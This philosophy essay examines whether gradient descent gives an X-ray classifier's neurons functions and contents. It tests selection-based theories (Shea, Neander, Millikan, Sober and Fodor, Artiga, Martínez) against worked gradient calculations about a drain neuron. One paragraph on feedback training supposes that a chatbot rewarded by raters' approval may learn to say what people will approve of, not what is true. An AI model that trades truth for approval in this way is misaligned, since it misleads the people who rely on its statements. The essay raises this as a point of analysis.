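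The lack of variants is a more serious difference. A function is supposed to be an effect that an item actually had, whereas a calculated slope describes how the error would change if a weight were different. But the program calculates the slope from a real run of the network. The neuron was active on particular scans and influenced the answers, and the resulting errors determined how its weights changed. The neuron's past effects therefore help to explain its present weights, even though the network had no competing variants.

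Shea's definition of a function acquired by learning requires that producing an output has contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it. The definition doesn't require rivals. For example, a person learns to press the F key when she sees a certain image because earlier presses earned her points. Shea also counts near misses, where coming close to an outcome makes that outcome more likely next time. Gradient descent relies heavily on near misses. If the network gives a scan labelled "collapsed" a 60% probability of collapse, the next correction might raise it to 61%.

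Shea thinks that an animal that picks up a statistical association without any reward acquires a state with a very unspecific function, such as tracking something useful. The function becomes specific once the state guides behaviour and feedback stabilises that behaviour. The X-ray network gets feedback at every step, so this restriction doesn't exclude it.

The philosopher Justin Garson sets a stricter condition. On his theory, an item that never reproduced can have a function because a system kept it, but only if it belongs to a population whose members affect one another's chances of being kept. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, are an example, because a developing brain keeps some and eliminates others. The X-ray network belongs to such a population only if the engineers train several networks and keep the best. Its neurons might form a population of their own if one neuron's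 success affects what happens to the others.

### How credit reaches a neuron

Some readers who commented on the dialogue doubted that training acts on individual features. One wrote that selection pressures apply to the network as a whole and not necessarily to its components. This objection isn't sufficient, because natural selection acts on whole animals and their hearts still have functions. Gradient descent is more precise in this respect, since it calculates a separate correction for every weight.

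The calculation uses the chain rule, which finds the effect of a weight on the loss by multiplying the effects along the route between them. Suppose the drain neuron receives inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, through weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and passes its activity to the final score through a weight *v*. Let *y* be 1 if the label is "collapsed" and 0 if it isn't. With the loss measured in bits, the slope for one incoming weight on one scan is

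∂L/∂wᵢ = 1.44 × (p − y) × v × g × xᵢ

where *g* is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. The term *p* − *y* is the error in the answer, and *v* is the neuron's influence on that answer. In a deeper network, *v* becomes a sum over all the routes from the neuron to the answer.

Suppose that early in training *p* is 0.6 on every scan with a drain, *v* is 0.5, and one input is 0.8. On each of the 475 scans with both a drain and a collapse, the slope is about −0.23, which pushes the weight up. On each of the 25 scans with a drain alone, the slope is about +0.35, which pushes it down. The upward pushes total about 110 and the downward pushes about 9, so the weight rises until *p* reaches 0.95. At that point the errors in each direction total 23.75 (475 × 0.05 and 25 × 0.95), and the weight stops moving.

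The program changes all the weights at once, so it might seem arbitrary to credit any particular one with the improvement. For small steps it isn't. If each weight moves by −η times its own slope, the loss on that batch changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ −η · Σ (∂L/∂w)²

and each weight contributes one term to the sum. Adding up the terms for a neuron's incoming weights gives the share of the improvement that came from changing what the neuron responds to. For larger steps the weights' effects interact, and the shares are no longer exact.

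The slope formula also shows which features get no credit. If a neuron is silent on every training scan, *g* is always 0 and its incoming weights never change. If nothing later in the network uses the neuron, *v* is 0 and the result is the same. Such neurons remain in the network because nothing removed them, not because they were useful.

A by-product can look just like a feature with a function. Suppose that *p* has reached 0.95 on the drain scans, and the engineers then add a second neuron with an outgoing weight of zero. Its random incoming weights happen to make it active on the same 500 scans as the first. Its outgoing weight would grow if using the neuron could reduce the remaining errors, but the pushes from the 475 scans and the 25 scans cancel out, so the weight stays at zero. Both neurons carry 1 bit of information about the drain, but only the first has helped to lower the loss.

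In this case the first neuron removed the errors that the second could have corrected, so training didn't recruit the second. Neurons in one network can therefore compete, which is roughly what Garson's theory requires. The match is only rough because gradient descent mostly reshapes neurons instead of keeping some and discarding others.

The points above do not answer another commenter's objection. The commenter suggested that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components that each respond to an odd mixture, such as a horse, a cow at night, a submarine or a tarantula's back leg, provided that there are enough of them in a suitable arrangement. A neuron's credit depends on how much it helps *given what the other neurons do*. If later layers can separate the horses from the submarines, a neuron that responds to such a mixture may get as much credit as one that responds only to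 horses. Credit can therefore show that training favoured a feature, but not that the feature has a content we would recognise.

Elements found by a sparse autoencoder need separate treatment because the autoencoder has its own loss, which rewards it for reconstructing the first network's activity from a few entries. An element's own training history therefore concerns reconstruction, not X-rays. The element may pick out a direction that the first network uses, and training may have given that direction credit. The element may also be an artefact. One commenter observed that a "cat" element that also responds to raccoons could mean that the network's cat detector makes mistakes, or that the autoencoder has measured the detector badly.

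Shea's theory depends less than the others on crediting individual components, because he assigns functions acquired by learning to the outputs of a whole system rather than to its components. Dretske's theory requires that training recruited the particular state, and Neander's and Millikan's require that training gave functions to the parts that produce or use the state.

### Labels, text and the world

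The loss depends on the label, not on whether the lung has collapsed, so the X-ray neuron could still represent *the report says collapse*. The wider question is what a network succeeds at when its loss falls.

Philosophers have discussed this mostly for large language models, which learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. Petersen remarks in the dialogue that when such a model produces "the earth is flat", people can call the statement false, but by the model's own standard the statement may be a good prediction of the text. Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, assumes that training can lead a network to represent its training data or more general properties of those data, which leaves room for representations of both text and the world.

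Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would benefit from some internal grasp of physics. They rely partly on an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and the probes had an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations corresponding to a square, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

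The experiment makes it plausible that training favoured the internal states because they helped with prediction, but it doesn't settle whether those states represent the board. The moves so far determine the position, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a fact about the list of moves. Saying that the state tracks one as a means of tracking the other doesn't settle the question either, since the frog also caught dark specks as a means of getting food. Neander's causal requirement would at least rule out the next token as the content, because the token doesn't cause the activity that predicts it.

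Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a language model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from its *ultimate* functions, the broader goals it achieves by doing so. They think the clearest source of an ultimate function that concerns the world is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's outputs by criteria that usually include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the model to score well with the second network. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that the model acquires the function of producing true statements and misrepresents the world when it produces false ones.

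They are more tentative about models trained on prediction alone. They allow that a model trained on game moves may acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because a game has a small world of its own, with pieces and positions that aren't parts of language. But they deny that taking images as input is enough, since CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, has no obvious function that concerns the world.

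The X-ray network resembles CLIP because it tries to match a picture to a piece of text. It resembles a chatbot trained on human feedback because the person who wrote the text was trying to get something right. But this second resemblance exposes a weakness in the argument about feedback. The chatbot is rewarded by a second network for whatever that network predicts people will prefer. If the people who rank the outputs share a false belief, the chatbot can lose reward for stating the truth. Their approval is then a proxy for the truth, as the radiologist's report is a proxy for the state of the lung, and the history of rewards fits *people will approve of this* at least as well as *this is true*.

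One way to connect the feature's function to the lung is to ask why the engineers used those labels. They chose radiologists' reports because the reports usually describe the lung correctly, so the condition of the lungs helps to explain why the network was rewarded as it was. But this explanation depends on what the engineers wanted, and Shea sets such intentions aside. It may still be acceptable to someone who only wants to understand an X-ray network and is willing to take the engineers' thoughts for granted.

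In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's contents may not match human concepts at all. Its training and conditions for success are unlike ours, so it may track properties that help with prediction but that we have never distinguished. If so, the five contents proposed for the X-ray neuron may all be wrong.

### Which training counts

Suppose the engineers started with a network that somebody else had *pretrained* to name objects in millions of photographs. One of its neurons already responded to thin bright lines, which had helped the network recognise wires and drinking straws. The engineers then *fine-tuned* the network (trained it further) on X-rays. To save computing time, they froze the early layers, so only the weights after this neuron could change.

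Fine-tuning therefore did not change what the neuron responds to, but it shaped the layers that treat the neuron's activity as a sign of a collapsed lung. On Neander's theory, the producer's history matters, and that history involved only photographs, so the neuron should represent a thin bright line or some object in the photographs. On Millikan's theory, the consumer's history matters, and the consumer acquired its present role through training on X-rays, so the content could be *collapse* or *the report says collapse*.

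Shea calls his view a "very modern history" theory because a system can acquire functions from recent feedback, whatever its earlier history. He accepts that functions from different sources can conflict. For example, a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres in its own brain has acquired a function by learning, even though the behaviour does nothing for its survival. On this theory, the fine-tuned network could therefore acquire the function of flagging collapsed lungs without first losing its earlier functions.

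Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on the later stage, arguing that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning *because* they carry relevant information. This is possible, but a feature can also persist because fine-tuning never affected it. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the original network, with no layers frozen, on scans that doctors took before any treatment. None of these scans shows a drain, so the drain neuron is silent throughout, *g* is 0, and the neuron's incoming weights don't change. Unless changes in earlier layers disturb its inputs, the neuron will still respond to drains, although fine-tuning never favoured it for doing so. To attribute its survival to fine-tuning, a researcher would need evidence that the neuron got credit at that stage.

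Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend the idea of learning further, to a model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The model's weights don't change, and whatever it has learned disappears afterwards. They think the examples can still set a standard of success that concerns the world. This is hard to reconcile with Shea's definition, because the model is expected to succeed before it has produced any answers of its own or received any feedback.

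### A network with no history

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of a person. Philosophers use this duplicate, called *Swampman*, to test theories that make content depend on history. The equivalent for networks is a faulty disk that fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of the trained X-ray network exactly. (An ordinary copy is different, because its weights come from the trained network.) The two networks have the same activations on every scan and respond identically to every alteration. But on a selection-based theory, the neuron in the trained network can have content while its twin has none, so only the first can misrepresent a patient with a drain and a healthy lung.

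Shea accepts this kind of result. He imagines that lightning creates two monkeys, one that reaches for grapes accurately and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right. He argues that at the moment of creation, neither monkey gets it right or wrong in any substantial sense. The difference appears once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, because its way of reaching has then helped it survive and learn.

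The accidental network wouldn't make this progress if its weights stayed fixed, because it isn't an organism and would never learn. If the hospital resumed training on the same thousand scans, the opposing pushes on the drain neuron's weights would cancel out on average, leaving them where chance had put them. But training would now reverse small changes that raised the loss. This feedback would presumably begin to stabilise the network's answers, so the network could acquire functions without changing noticeably.

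*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids this result by making functions depend on present use. If people design, deploy or use a system to do something, that is the system's *deployment function*, and a component's function is whatever it does to contribute to that. The accidental network would have functions as soon as a hospital used it to find collapsed lungs. Hurshman had argued in 2024 that people's intentions can't give functions to the components of an opaque network, because its engineers have no beliefs about how those components work. The 2026 paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

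The paper also argues that deployment functions suit interpretability research, which mostly aims to predict and prevent failures in current use. This is an advantage over a theory that treats the two identical networks differently. But deployment functions make a neuron's content depend on who is using the network. If a second hospital used the same network only to check that patients' drains were in place, the same neuron could represent something else there. Even in the first hospital, the neuron helps find collapsed lungs by responding to drains, so it isn't obvious whether its function is to carry information about the lung or the drain.

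### Mistakes that training never corrected

A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue objected that past selection can't explain why the response to a cow at night is a mistake. If none of a person's ancestors saw a cow at night, selection never acted against the response. The commenter proposed looking at future selection instead, so that the response would be a malfunction if it were going to be corrected, for example by a friend who points out the cow's horns.

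The objection applies fully to a heart monitor's wire that never appeared in training, but it has less force for drains without a collapse, because the 25 training scans of that kind did push against the neuron's response. Future selection is a poor substitute for past selection. Shea rejects forward-looking functions because too many outcomes *could* be stabilised in some circumstances, and because a later correction can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. A network with fixed weights may also never be corrected again.

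Another commenter rejected functions and proposed that a neuron's response is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night will be surprised when she shines a torch on it, because she expects to see a horse. If she instead expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, then *horse or cow at night* may accurately describe what the neuron means. A further comment suggested that beliefs are only about how past and present observations bear on future ones, and Wentworth replied that this was much closer to his view.

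By this standard, the drain neuron is not at fault on the thousand X-rays, because the network's answer of 95% matches how often patients with drains have a collapse. In a ward where half the patients with drains had already recovered, the same answer would be a bad prediction, but the fault could again lie in the later layers. And the state of a patient's lung can make the output a bad prediction only if the output is about lungs rather than radiologists' reports.

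## Why selection does not separate properties that coincide in training

A theory that bases content on function needs the function to single out one property. Suppose the engineers remove the fifty scans that show a collapsed lung or a drain but not both. Of the remaining scans, 475 show both and 475 show neither. Even if gradient descent gives the neuron a function, the following argument seems to show that no selection-based theory can determine which of the two properties the neuron represents.

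1. A feature represents the property that it has the function of tracking.
2. Whatever explains why training kept the feature determines that function.
3. In the training data, a drain is present exactly when a collapse is.
4. Given the starting weights, every change to the weights depends only on those data.
5. So training can't have favoured the feature for tracking one property rather than the other, and its function doesn't settle which one it represents.

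Philosophers call this result *indeterminacy*. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) calls a theory of content indeterminate if some representation meets its conditions for having two or more contents. This is different from a theory that assigns the representation no content. An indeterminate theory can still rule out some contents. For example, it could fail to settle whether the neuron represents drains or collapses but still exclude broken ribs.

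### Swapping the labels

The fourth step has a simple proof. Imagine that the engineers train a second network, with labels from the hospital's record of drain insertions instead of the radiologists' reports on lungs, and that both sets of records are accurate. Let xᵢ stand for the pixels of scan *i*. Let cᵢ be 1 if the patient has a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and let dᵢ do the same for drains. The first network's weights change by the rule

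w ← w − η · average of ∂ℓ(xᵢ, cᵢ, w)/∂w

where ℓ is the loss on one scan and the average covers the scans in a batch. The second network's rule has dᵢ in place of cᵢ. Since cᵢ = dᵢ on every scan, the two averages are equal whenever the two networks have the same weights. If both start from the same random weights and receive the scans in the same order, their weights are still equal after one step, and therefore after two, and so on to the end of training. The size of the network and the choice of loss make no difference. Nobody could tell from the finished weights, or from a complete log of how they changed, which set of records the engineers had used.

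But the proof concerns only the labels. It leaves the pixels alone, and a drain and a collapsed lung leave different marks on an image. As before, the slope for one of the neuron's incoming weights is proportional to

(p − y) × v × g × xⱼ

In the first network, the collapse affects this product through the label *y*, because a radiologist reported it. If the neuron's inputs come from the pixels around the drain, the drain affects the product through the input xⱼ and through *g*, which is 1 only when the neuron is active. If the drain had not shown on the image, the neuron would have been inactive and its incoming weights would not have changed. If the drain had shown but the lung had been healthy, the radiologist would have written a different report, and the same activity would have lowered those weights.

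Both properties therefore helped cause the changes that produced the neuron, although they coincided on every scan. Whether training favoured the neuron for tracking one of them depends on what "explains" means in the second premise.

### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the example of a child's toy in 1984 to show that an explanation can separate properties that always occur together. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the toy as a cylinder with three levels. The layers between the levels have holes, which are bigger in the upper layer than in the lower one. When a child puts in small red balls, medium-sized blue balls and large yellow balls and shakes the cylinder, only the red balls reach the bottom.

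Every ball at the bottom is both red and small, so there has been selection *of* red balls and *of* small balls. But there has been selection *for* smallness only, because size determined which balls fell through. Sober tests this by imagining balls with only one of the two properties. A small blue ball would have reached the bottom, but a large red one would not have.

The same test works on some properties of a neuron. Suppose the drain neuron is the 212th in its layer. By keeping the neuron that responds to drains, training also kept the 212th neuron, since they are the same neuron. The loss would have fallen just as much if the neuron had responded to drains from position 213, but not if it had stayed in position 212 and responded randomly, so training selected for the response and not for the position.

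The test does not separate the drain from the collapse. Without the drain, the neuron would have been silent, and without the collapse, its activity would have raised the loss. Both properties therefore made a difference to selection, unlike the colour of the balls.

### Fodor's argument against selection for a property

Fodor denies that selection can favour one of two properties that always coincide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1990 version of the argument assumes, for simplicity, that all flies and only flies are small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat. If snapping at flies was good for frogs, snapping at small, dark, moving things was equally good for them. We can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and Fodor argues that if the detector's content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

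The standard reply is that selection for a property depends on what that property causes, and two properties can coincide perfectly even when only one of them causes anything. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini answered this in *What Darwin Got Wrong* and in a later response to their critics. They agree that the heart's pumping helps an animal survive and its thumping doesn't, and that scientists can find this out. But they deny that natural selection, as Darwin's theory describes it, could distinguish the two. In their words, "All natural selection can do is recognize correlations between phenotypic traits and fitness". Two traits that always occur together correlate equally with fitness.

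Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that "selection for" already has a causal meaning. He defines it so that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Biologists can test such claims, much as a drinker could try whisky and ice separately to find out which makes him tipsy. If two genes always occur together in the wild, biologists can disable one, then the other, then both in the laboratory. The fact they discover is about a mindless process, even though the experimenters themselves have minds.

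Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that this definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", then saying that a trait succeeded because it was selected for explains nothing. But the definition still allows a real explanation, because the effects of past hearts explain a different fact, that animals have hearts now. Shaking the toy also sorts balls by size without anything in the toy having to recognise size.

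Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argue that a claim about selection for one of two coinciding traits implies a claim about what would have happened if the traits had not occurred together, and that only a mind or a set of general laws could make this second claim true. They doubt that there are laws of evolution, because creatures and environments interact in too many different ways. Sober answers that biology has many general models that support claims about what would have happened. For example, a model from the biologist Ronald Fisher implies that in certain populations with too many males there will be selection for producing daughters.

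Gradient descent meets this demand more easily than evolution does. Its update rule is completely general, so anyone can use it to calculate how a weight would have changed if the scan or the label had been different. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that natural selection has no access to an organism's internal structure. Gradient descent uses the network's internal connections, so it can credit one neuron and not another that is active on the same scans. Their objection therefore has little force against functions for features that coincide *inside* the network.

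The argument that selection cannot separate coinciding properties is stronger for properties outside the network, because the update rule has no term for lungs or tubes. Sober's reply shows that there can still be a fact about which of these properties caused the numbers in the rule. If only one did, that fact is enough to separate them. In the X-ray data both did, so the reply does not separate them, and the same problem arises for the frog.

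*Darwin and Disjunction*, Shapiro's 1992 reply to Fodor, explains what a state represents by the problem it solves. Shapiro argues that a representational state solves a problem of selection only under some descriptions, and that branches of biology such as foraging theory depend on choosing those descriptions. Finding food solves a hungry frog's problem, but finding dark specks solves it only if the specks are food. The hospital's first network had the problem of matching reports of collapse, so on this reasoning its neuron should represent collapse. The neuron in the second network should represent the drain, because that network was trained on the record of insertions. The two networks have the same weights, so the difference in what their neurons represent has to come from how the labels were made.

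### Descriptions that may not compete

Many defenders of selection-based theories argue from what would have happened if the world had been different. Frogs would not have evolved to catch small, dark things if those things had not been flies, and they would have evolved to detect red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. The link with flies therefore seems more robust than the link with small, dark things, and these defenders conclude that the frog represents flies. Millikan and Shapiro go further and argue that the frog represents food, because frogs would have ignored flies if flies had not been food. By the same reasoning, the X-ray neuron represents collapsed lungs, because the network would have learned some other mark instead of drains if that mark had accompanied collapsed lungs.

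Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, argue that this reasoning sets no limit on how general the represented property can be. As Artiga reports their argument, if food had not increased the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. The frog would then represent *something that enhances fitness*, and so would every other animal with an evolved representation, whether it is looking for a mate or hiding from a hawk. Likewise, if detecting collapses had not lowered a network's loss, training would have produced a different detector that did. Every useful feature in every network would then represent *something that lowers the loss*.

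Goode and Griffiths blame the error on comparing properties at different levels of explanation. A polar bear's coat is warm and heavy, and we can sensibly ask whether there was selection for warmth or for weight, because these are rival explanations of why bears have thick coats. We shouldn't ask whether there was selection for warmth or for enhancing fitness, because being warm is how the coat enhances fitness. They think the descriptions of the frog are related in the same way. "Moving black dot" suits a study of the frog's nerves, "fly" suits ecology, and "fitness-enhancing thing" suits population genetics. They accept that the function is indeterminate, but regard this as harmless.

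Artiga disagrees with both sides. He interprets "different levels" as the relation between being red and being coloured. Nothing can be red without being coloured, so Sober's test, which requires imagining the two properties apart, can't be applied to them. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, and a fly could fail to be food. The properties in each of these pairs are different, so talk of levels doesn't rule out comparing them. He also objects that if the frog's content depends on a biologist's purposes, the theory no longer explains content in natural terms.

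By Artiga's criterion, the drain and the collapse are not at different levels, since a patient can have either one without the other. The drain and the disjunction *collapse or drain* are at different levels, since no scan could have the drain without satisfying the disjunction. Goode and Griffiths are right about the drain and the disjunction, but not about the drain and the collapse, the pair that matters most to the hospital.

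Artiga thinks the reasoning from imagined alternatives fails for another reason. Sober asks whether the same result would follow if one property of the ball were different but the toy and the shaking stayed the same. In the argument about frogs, the flies change, but so does the frog's visual system. If the visual system stayed as it is, frogs would go hungry whichever property flies lost. All the candidate properties were causes of the frog's success, whereas Sober's test separates causes from properties that merely accompany them.

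Artiga then asks whether the reasoning holds without Sober's support. Suppose flies nourish frogs because they contain a certain protein. If flies had lacked it, frogs might have switched to other prey that had it, or they might have kept catching flies and adapted to digest them differently. The outcome would have depended on whether the other prey was poisonous, too fast or too big. Artiga finds it implausible that facts about animals the frog never hunted determine what its cells represent now.

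This objection seems just as strong for the X-ray network. If the scans had shown no drains, the network might have learned to detect the edge of the shrunken lung. With blurrier images, it might have relied on another sign, such as how very ill patients lie in bed. The engineers could retrain the network to find out, but it would be odd if what the present neuron represents depended on how sharp the images were in a training run that never happened.

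### Which property, how far out, how specific

Writers on indeterminacy often conflate three different questions. One is which of two coinciding properties a feature represents, and the clearest case is the hospital logo from the previous sections. The logo appears on collapse scans only because those scans came from one site, and neither the logo nor the collapse causes the other. If a scan had only one of them, whether the feature was right would at least depend on which one the feature represents.

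Some properties always occur together. Fodor's later examples include having three sides and having three angles, and having a heart and having a kidney. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that if two properties have exactly the same causal powers, they are arguably one property under two names, so there is nothing to choose between. If their powers differ, as those of hearts and kidneys do, a system can be sensitive to one and not the other, and selection can favour only the sensitivity the system has. Bergman raises the possibility that a frog's cells represent *an insect before a certain future date, or an airgun pellet after it*. Every insect that past frogs caught fits this description. The X-ray equivalent is *a drain before the network's release, or a wire afterwards*, and no training scan could count against it. Bergman thinks a theory may exclude such contents using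 a general distinction between natural and artificial similarities, which philosophers need for other purposes.

A second question is where the content lies on a causal chain, such as the one from collapse to drain to bright line to neuron. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, explains that theories favouring the end of the chain closest to the neuron may arrive at implausibly close contents, such as a shadow on the retina or the activity of neighbouring neurons. Philosophers call this the *input problem*. If every drain produces a bright line, scans without a collapse don't help to choose between the two.

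The third question is how specific the content is. Martínez imagines a creature, Democritus, with a mechanism that switches on near anything orange and round and makes him grab and eat it. Most such things are peaches, which are good for him. A theory that includes every condition for a peach to benefit him, as in Hall's objection about diseases and crows, ends up with a content like *something good for Democritus*, which is the *output problem*. For the X-ray neuron, the possible contents range from *tube* to *chest drain* to *chest drain in a patient whose collapse the radiologist will report*.

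The drain and the collapse raise two of these questions at once, because the collapse coincides with the drain and also comes earlier in the chain that leads to the neuron. More varied data can break the coincidence, but the collapse will still come earlier in the chain. Neander makes the same point about the frog, arguing that there would have been selection for every step from the dark speck to the meal even if many dark specks were not food and much food was not dark.

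### When fifty scans separate the properties

Even with the fifty dissociating scans put back, the neuron's benefit to the network doesn't show which property it tracked. If we describe the neuron as a drain detector, it made 500 correct detections. If we describe it as a collapse detector, it made 475 correct detections and 25 false alarms that increased the loss. Both descriptions give the same total reduction in loss, about 357 bits compared with a network that always answers 50%, because they cover the same 500 activations. Martínez proves the same equality for Democritus, whose mechanism contributes equally to his fitness whether we call it a detector of peaches or of orange, round things.

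The gradient distinguishes the two properties because it also shows how the loss would change if the network used something else. Suppose the network relies only on the drain and has settled at *p* = 0.95 when a drain is present and 0.05 when none is. Suppose we then add a unit whose value is +1 for a collapse and −1 for no collapse, with an outgoing weight of zero. With the loss in natural logarithms, the pull on that weight from one scan is (*y* − *p*) times the unit's value. The table shows this pull and the pull on a drain unit coded the same way.

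| Scans | Number | y − p | Total pull, collapse unit | Total pull, drain unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse and drain | 475 | +0.05 | +23.75 | +23.75 |
| Collapse only | 25 | +0.95 | +23.75 | −23.75 |
| Drain only | 25 | −0.95 | +23.75 | −23.75 |
| Neither | 475 | −0.05 | +23.75 | +23.75 |
| All | 1,000 | | +95 | 0 |

The average pull towards the collapse unit is 0.095 per scan (95/1,000), or 0.137 if we measure the loss in bits. The pulls on the drain unit cancel. The whole difference comes from the fifty scans that show only one of the properties, since the other 950 pull equally on both units.

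When the two properties coincide perfectly, this difference disappears. The two units have the same value on every scan, so their outgoing weights receive the same update at every training step. If one weight starts out larger, it stays larger by the same amount. Chance, rather than any fact about lungs or drains, would then determine how much the network relies on each unit.

With the fifty scans and a perfect collapse unit available, the network would learn to use that unit, and the weight on it would keep growing. The drain unit's weight, which must be about 2.94 to produce an answer of 95%, would fall towards 1.47. So even a network that classified every training scan correctly could keep a working drain detector.

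But the calculation assumes that the collapse unit already exists. A real network has to learn one from pixels, and the pull on an early, rough version is weaker. If a unit matches the state of the lung on 60% of scans, and its mistakes are unrelated to drains, the pull on it is a fifth as strong, or 0.019. If the images are too coarse to show a small collapse, no adjustment of the weights can produce a reliable detector.

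Learning the drain first also weakens the pull towards learning anything else. At the start of training, when the network outputs 50% for every scan, a ready-made collapse unit would get a pull of 0.5 and a ready-made drain unit 0.45. These are nearly equal, so the network could easily learn whichever property is easier to detect from the pixels, although only experiments can show which properties real networks tend to learn. Once the network relies on the drain, the pull towards collapse drops from 0.5 to 0.095.

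The network can also reduce its remaining errors without representing collapse. If a unit is active on only the 25 drain-only scans, training would push its weight towards a negative value, because that would lower the network's output where it is too high. Such a unit might respond to accidental details of those 25 images, in which case it would help on the training scans but wouldn't help with new patients. The engineers may also stop training before a collapse detector has formed.

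### A neuron that goes on following the drain

Suppose training on the thousand scans ends with the neuron still responding to the drain and no collapse detector. On Neander's theory, the training pressure towards a collapse detector doesn't affect what this neuron represents, because selection can't favour a sensitivity the system never had. Whether the neuron represents the drain or the collapse still depends on whether her theory counts causes that act through a doctor's decision. If it excludes them, the neuron represents the drain, and gradient descent weakened a correct response on the 25 drain-only scans.

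On Dretske's strict theory, any one of the drain-only scans is enough to exclude *collapse*. On Millikan's theory, the same scans support *collapse* if the consumer is the rest of the network, because the neuron's activity raised the loss even though a drain was present. They also support *collapse* on Shea's test, but not on his reasoning about ALCOVE.

Under perfect coincidence, Millikan's theory has to draw on more than the training scans' pixels and label values. The neuron's activity lowered the loss in the hospital's first network because a collapsed lung had led a radiologist to write "collapse", and in the second because an inserted drain had led someone to record the insertion. If those causes are part of the explanation of success, the neuron in the first network represents collapse and its counterpart in the second represents the drain, even though the two networks received identical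 updates throughout. The argument at the start of this section then fails at its last step, because the updates are not the whole history. If only the numbers in the updates count, the argument succeeds, and the two neurons have the same undecided content.

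## Proposed ways to settle the content, and the case for leaving it unsettled

Most replies to the indeterminacy argument keep selection and add a rule for choosing among the properties that selection leaves as candidates. Such a rule can pick the wrong property even if it always picks exactly one. Martínez says a theory has an *adequacy problem* if it assigns contents that our intuitions rule out. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* repeats Neander's example of a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday. Nobody would accept that theory, even though it avoids indeterminacy.

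### Explaining success without a second correlation

Shea's rule picks the property whose correlation with a state explains the system's success without relying on a further correlation. For the X-ray neuron, the rule gave *collapsed lung* under his reasoning about the frog and *chest drain* under his reasoning about ALCOVE. An objector could say that the rule therefore hasn't settled what the neuron represents.

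A defender could reply that the choice between them depends on the network's later steps. Suppose a later unit combines the drain neuron's output with other signs, such as the edge of the shrunken lung, and activates when together they indicate a collapse. The sequence from line to drain to collapse then describes steps the network takes, which favours *drain*. If the neuron alone determines the answer, the network has no separate step for detecting a collapse, and the reasoning about the frog is stronger.

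Shea's treatment of indeterminacy also appeals to natural properties. That appeal would exclude artificial combinations such as *a drain before the network's release, or a wire afterwards*, and probably *collapse or drain*. It wouldn't help us choose between a drain and a collapsed lung, since each is an ordinary thing for a doctor to look for.

### Building one content out of many

Martínez thinks that theorists are wrong to try to filter the candidates down to one. He examines a filter that Millikan added to her theory, the requirement that the producer of a representation be able to pick up signs of what it represents. Her example is a male hoverfly that chases anything casting the right kind of shadow on his eye. Neander had objected that on Millikan's theory the male represents *a fertile female that won't be eaten before she reproduces*, since only such females helped to produce descendants.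 Millikan answered that the male's eye isn't sensitive to any sign of fertility.

Martínez replies that a detector can carry information about a property without being able to detect it. The hoverfly's detector responds equally to fertile and infertile females, but most females are fertile, so the detector is still more likely to fire when a fertile female is present. Similarly, the X-ray neuron doesn't respond to a patient's age, but it is active on every scan that shows a drain in a patient over sixty and on only half of all scans. By this measure, it carries information about drains in patients over sixty.

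Martínez combines the candidates instead of filtering them. Democritus has his mechanism for catching orange, round things because properties that were easy to detect, such as being orange and round, regularly occurred together with useful ones, such as being nutritious. They kept occurring together because peaches grow into trees that bear more peaches. Philosophers call a group of properties that some causal process holds together a *homeostatic property cluster*, and some of them think that many natural kinds are such clusters. On Martínez's theory, the cluster is the content, so Democritus represents a peach.

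Artiga restates the recipe in three steps:

1. List all the properties that the mechanism has the function of indicating.
2. Find the process that keeps those properties together.
3. Of the clusters that this process maintains, choose the one that includes every property on the list and the fewest others.

The last step keeps the content from growing without limit. Without it, the content could be the whole Earth, because the Earth is one self-regulating system according to the Gaia hypothesis.

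For the X-ray neuron, the list includes the bright line, the tube, the collapse and the radiologist's report. These occur together because doctors put drains into patients with collapsed lungs and radiologists write down what they see. The smallest cluster that contains all of them is something like *a collapsed lung under treatment*, which wasn't among the five contents proposed at the start. If that is the content, the neuron was correctly inactive on the 25 scans of untreated collapses. Its activity on the 25 drain-only scans is harder to judge, because something can belong to a cluster while lacking one of its usual properties. A patient whose lung has healed but who still has the drain might count as a late stage of the same case.

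Artiga objects that the recipe doesn't exclude things near the start of perception, so the dragonfly's cluster would include the pattern of light on its eye along with the properties of a mosquito. Artiga also objects that we may have no word for such a mixture. The mixture is less of a problem for the X-ray neuron, because a bright line on a scan is a normal part of a treated collapse.

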